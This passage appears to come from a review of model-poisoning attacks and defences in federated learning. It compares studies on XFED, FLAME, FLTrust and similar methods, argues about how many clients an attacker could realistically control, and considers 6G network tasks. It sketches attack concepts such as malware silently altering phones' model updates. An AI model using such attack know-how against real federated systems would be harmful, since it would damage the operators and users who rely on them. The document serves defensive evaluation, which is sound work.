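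It is also unclear whether they tested FLAME in its original form. They describe it as a filter that removes updates too far from the shared model, and don't mention its clustering, clipping or noise. Their description of FreqFed also differs from the published method. If their code matches these descriptions, the results are weak evidence of how well the published defences work.

The figures for rival attacks may also be unreliable. Many of them are identical to two decimal places for the two Fashion-MNIST networks, which is very unlikely in separate experiments and suggests a copying error. XFED's own figures don't repeat in this way, but the possible error in the others makes the claim that it outperforms older attacks less certain.

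The main tests used IID data for every dataset except HAR. IID data favours the median and Multi-Krum because they can discard unusual honest updates without losing a whole kind of data.

### A broader benchmark ranks them differently

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using IID and non-IID data and two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks were model poisoning. The table gives the model's accuracy averaged over those eight attacks and both training methods. The table includes DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, which searches for the direction in which the updates vary most.

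| Server's rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| Multi-Krum | 68% | 46.5% | 70% | 59% |
| Trimmed mean | 74% | 44% | 63% | 60% |
| Median | 89% | 56% | 72% | 66% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 75% | 60% |
| DnC | 96% | 70% | 76% | 64% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 74% | 70% |

FLAME did slightly better than the median in three of the four columns, so its collapse in the XFED tests does not prove that it is generally worse. Multi-Krum did worse than a plain average on MNIST, although Mouri and colleagues recommend it. FLTrust was the only defence that did well in both studies and the only one that kept most of its accuracy on non-IID MNIST data. However, its reference data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which an operator may not be able to arrange.

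FLAME is designed to stop backdoors, whereas XFED is an untargeted attack. In the seven tests that involved poisoned data, most of them backdoors, the mean attack success rate on MNIST was 77% with plain averaging, 42% with the median, 22% with FLAME and 19% with FLTrust. An operator concerned mainly about backdoors would therefore rank the median and FLAME differently from one concerned about a general loss of accuracy.

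The benchmark also shows that a defence can look excellent if it is tested only against a badly tuned attack. *A Little Is Enough* reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's original formula, which produced too small a shift. Sending random noise reduced average accuracy to 50%.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers assume far too many malicious clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to make 25% of the clients malicious. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

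One estimate, based on published surveys and discussions with experts, is that an attacker could realistically control at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Model poisoning is harder because the attacker has to break into the phone's software. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, rent a network of hacked devices or build one. They would then have to avoid anti-malware services and keep their code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much control over so many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

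An insider at the app's developer could reach far more clients. But Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the insider could probably also control the server, and no aggregation rule protects against a malicious server.

They tested these shares in simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. With a plain average, the paper's summary gives these accuracies:

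| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. That is generous, since one malicious client in 10,000 reduced accuracy by up to ten points. The paper also contradicts itself on FEMNIST, for which its results section reports a loss of about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning.

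The evidence for simple defences is stronger. When the server limited the length of updates, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point on all three datasets, even with 1% malicious clients. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, which need more computation, did no better under the same conditions. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than five points with length limits and did not fall with the other two rules. Limiting how much data each client can contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

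Much of the protection comes from how rarely the server picks an attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, only about 0.5% of rounds include an attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. Plain averaging is far less safe in such a system, because a single oversized update can ruin the average.

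Their measure of harm is also lenient, because it uses the highest accuracy reached in any round. A model that trained well and then collapsed would count as undamaged. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the final rounds, which would show the collapse.

### The reply that malware needs no coordination

Mouri and colleagues accept that coordinating 200,000 phones in a federation of a million would be impractical, but they argue that XFED doesn't need coordination. Malware could spread through a malicious app or a compromised software update, detect that the phone takes part in federated learning and alter its model updates without contacting anyone. There would be no control server for investigators to find, and the attack would continue even if they cleaned some of the phones. As precedents, they cite Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware, and Stuxnet, which attacked industrial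 equipment.

This answers the objection about coordination but not the one about access, because XFED's malware still has to break deep into each phone's software and keep up with changes to the app. The precedents show that malware can be stealthy and selective, but they don't show that it could capture 20% of the clients in a particular federation.

The two sets of experiments hardly overlap. Mouri and colleagues varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%, and even 1% is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. At 5%, XFED already broke FLAME and FoolsGold on MNIST. Mouri and colleagues didn't test a simple length limit on its own, so they haven't disproved the claim that it is enough when attackers are very rare.

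For 6G, the size of the federation may matter more than the total number of infected devices. If an edge server has 40 clients, one compromised sensor is 2.5% of the federation, or 250 times the 0.01% limit. If an attacker compromises a supplier that provided ten of the sensors, the share is 25%. Percentages estimated for a worldwide keyboard app don't apply to a federation this small.

A federation of NWDAFs is also small, but breaking into one is much harder. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unrealistic among a few large organisations, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning ineffective in that setting. But their argument concerns untargeted attacks, and they didn't test whether an attacker could plant a backdoor with so few clients.

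### Which attacks does the DFKI consider feasible?

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tried to separate practical threats to AI in mobile networks from theoretical ones. Sanon, Sant and Schotten, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, sorted published attacks into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Cheap enough to carry out, with a measurable effect | Fast gradient sign method (FGSM), universal perturbations |
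| Solvable | Practical, but existing measures can stop it | Attacks that need many queries to the model |
| Unrealistic | Unlikely to occur unless the operator is negligent | DeepFool |
| Impractical | Too costly for the attacker | L-BFGS |

Five of the 12 entries are realistic, but all 12 are evasion attacks on trained models. The paper names data poisoning and backdoors as threats but doesn't rate how realistic they are, so it can't settle the dispute over attacker shares.

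The ratings are also based on judgement rather than network measurements. All five realistic attacks require knowledge of the model's internals, which the paper elsewhere calls the least practical assumption. For one attack on federated learning, the paper recommends secure aggregation, which would prevent the server from checking individual updates for poison.

Sanon and colleagues offer a more useful method here, taken from earlier work, which multiplies an attack's probability by the harm it would cause. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs come from an attacker who always fools it. The model is then right 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05% of the time, so a robust replacement is worthwhile only if it is at least that accurate.

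The same reasoning applies to poisoning. In Mouri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 86.5% without an attack to 10.0% under XFED, while the median's fell from 82.4% to 56.3%. If all errors are equally harmful, the median is the better choice when the operator expects such an attack in more than about 8% of its training runs. On MNIST, where the median loses almost no accuracy, the threshold is about 0.6%. For a detector that protects a hospital or a power grid, an attack could do far more harm than everyday errors, which would lower the threshold.

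### Small pictures instead of network data

Four of the six datasets that Mouri and colleagues used contain images, as do both of those used by Zhang and colleagues and two of the three used by Shejwalkar and colleagues. None of the others contains network traffic or radio measurements. In their survey of the field, Raj P V and colleagues also found that MNIST and CIFAR-10 remain the standard tests and that a large part of the literature deals only with image classification. All six families of defence summarised in the survey rely on standard image collections for testing.

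Tests on easy images can hide a defence's weakness. Against XFED, the trimmed mean lost 15 points on MNIST and 51 on CIFAR-10, so it would have seemed fairly safe if tested only on MNIST.

Researchers also tend to make image data non-IID in one simple way, by giving each client more pictures of some classes than of others. Raj P V and colleagues warn that the same defence can behave very differently when the data is divided another way. They recommend varying how uneven the data is, combining several kinds of difference between clients and letting the data change over time. Zhang and colleagues note that few studies cover clients whose inputs look different or whose data is worse. Base stations have both problems because their equipment, surroundings and measurement errors differ.

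Intrusion detection has the most evidence of any network task, but the tests described earlier used different data, attacks and numbers of clients. None compared the main defences on the same traffic.

Other network tasks have been studied less. One exception is the 2025 simulation, described earlier, of base stations that learn when to sleep. Losada and colleagues' O-RAN study and the FedSAC radio simulations both used models trained on pictures.

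None of the three comparisons covers traffic forecasting or beam selection, in which a base station chooses the direction of a narrow radio beam. Results from image classification may not carry over to either task. A forecast is a number, so an attacker could make it slightly too low everywhere without causing any single obvious error. If the operator uses the forecast to switch off equipment, this small bias could overload the network at busy times.

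In beam selection, the best beam depends on the buildings around each station. Two honest stations may record almost the same measurements but need different beams, so their updates conflict even if every beam is equally common at both. Giving clients different shares of each class doesn't reproduce this conflict. Plain accuracy is also a poor measure because it treats all wrong beams equally, although a neighbouring beam may reduce speed only slightly and one in the opposite direction can break the connection.

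Sanon and colleagues say realistic tests are scarce because real-world datasets are lacking and operators have put few AI models into live networks. They warn that simulations often miss the complexity and randomness of a real mobile environment. Hussain and colleagues list benchmarks for vehicles, power grids and other physical systems connected over 6G among five open problems, and propose targets for 2027 and 2028.
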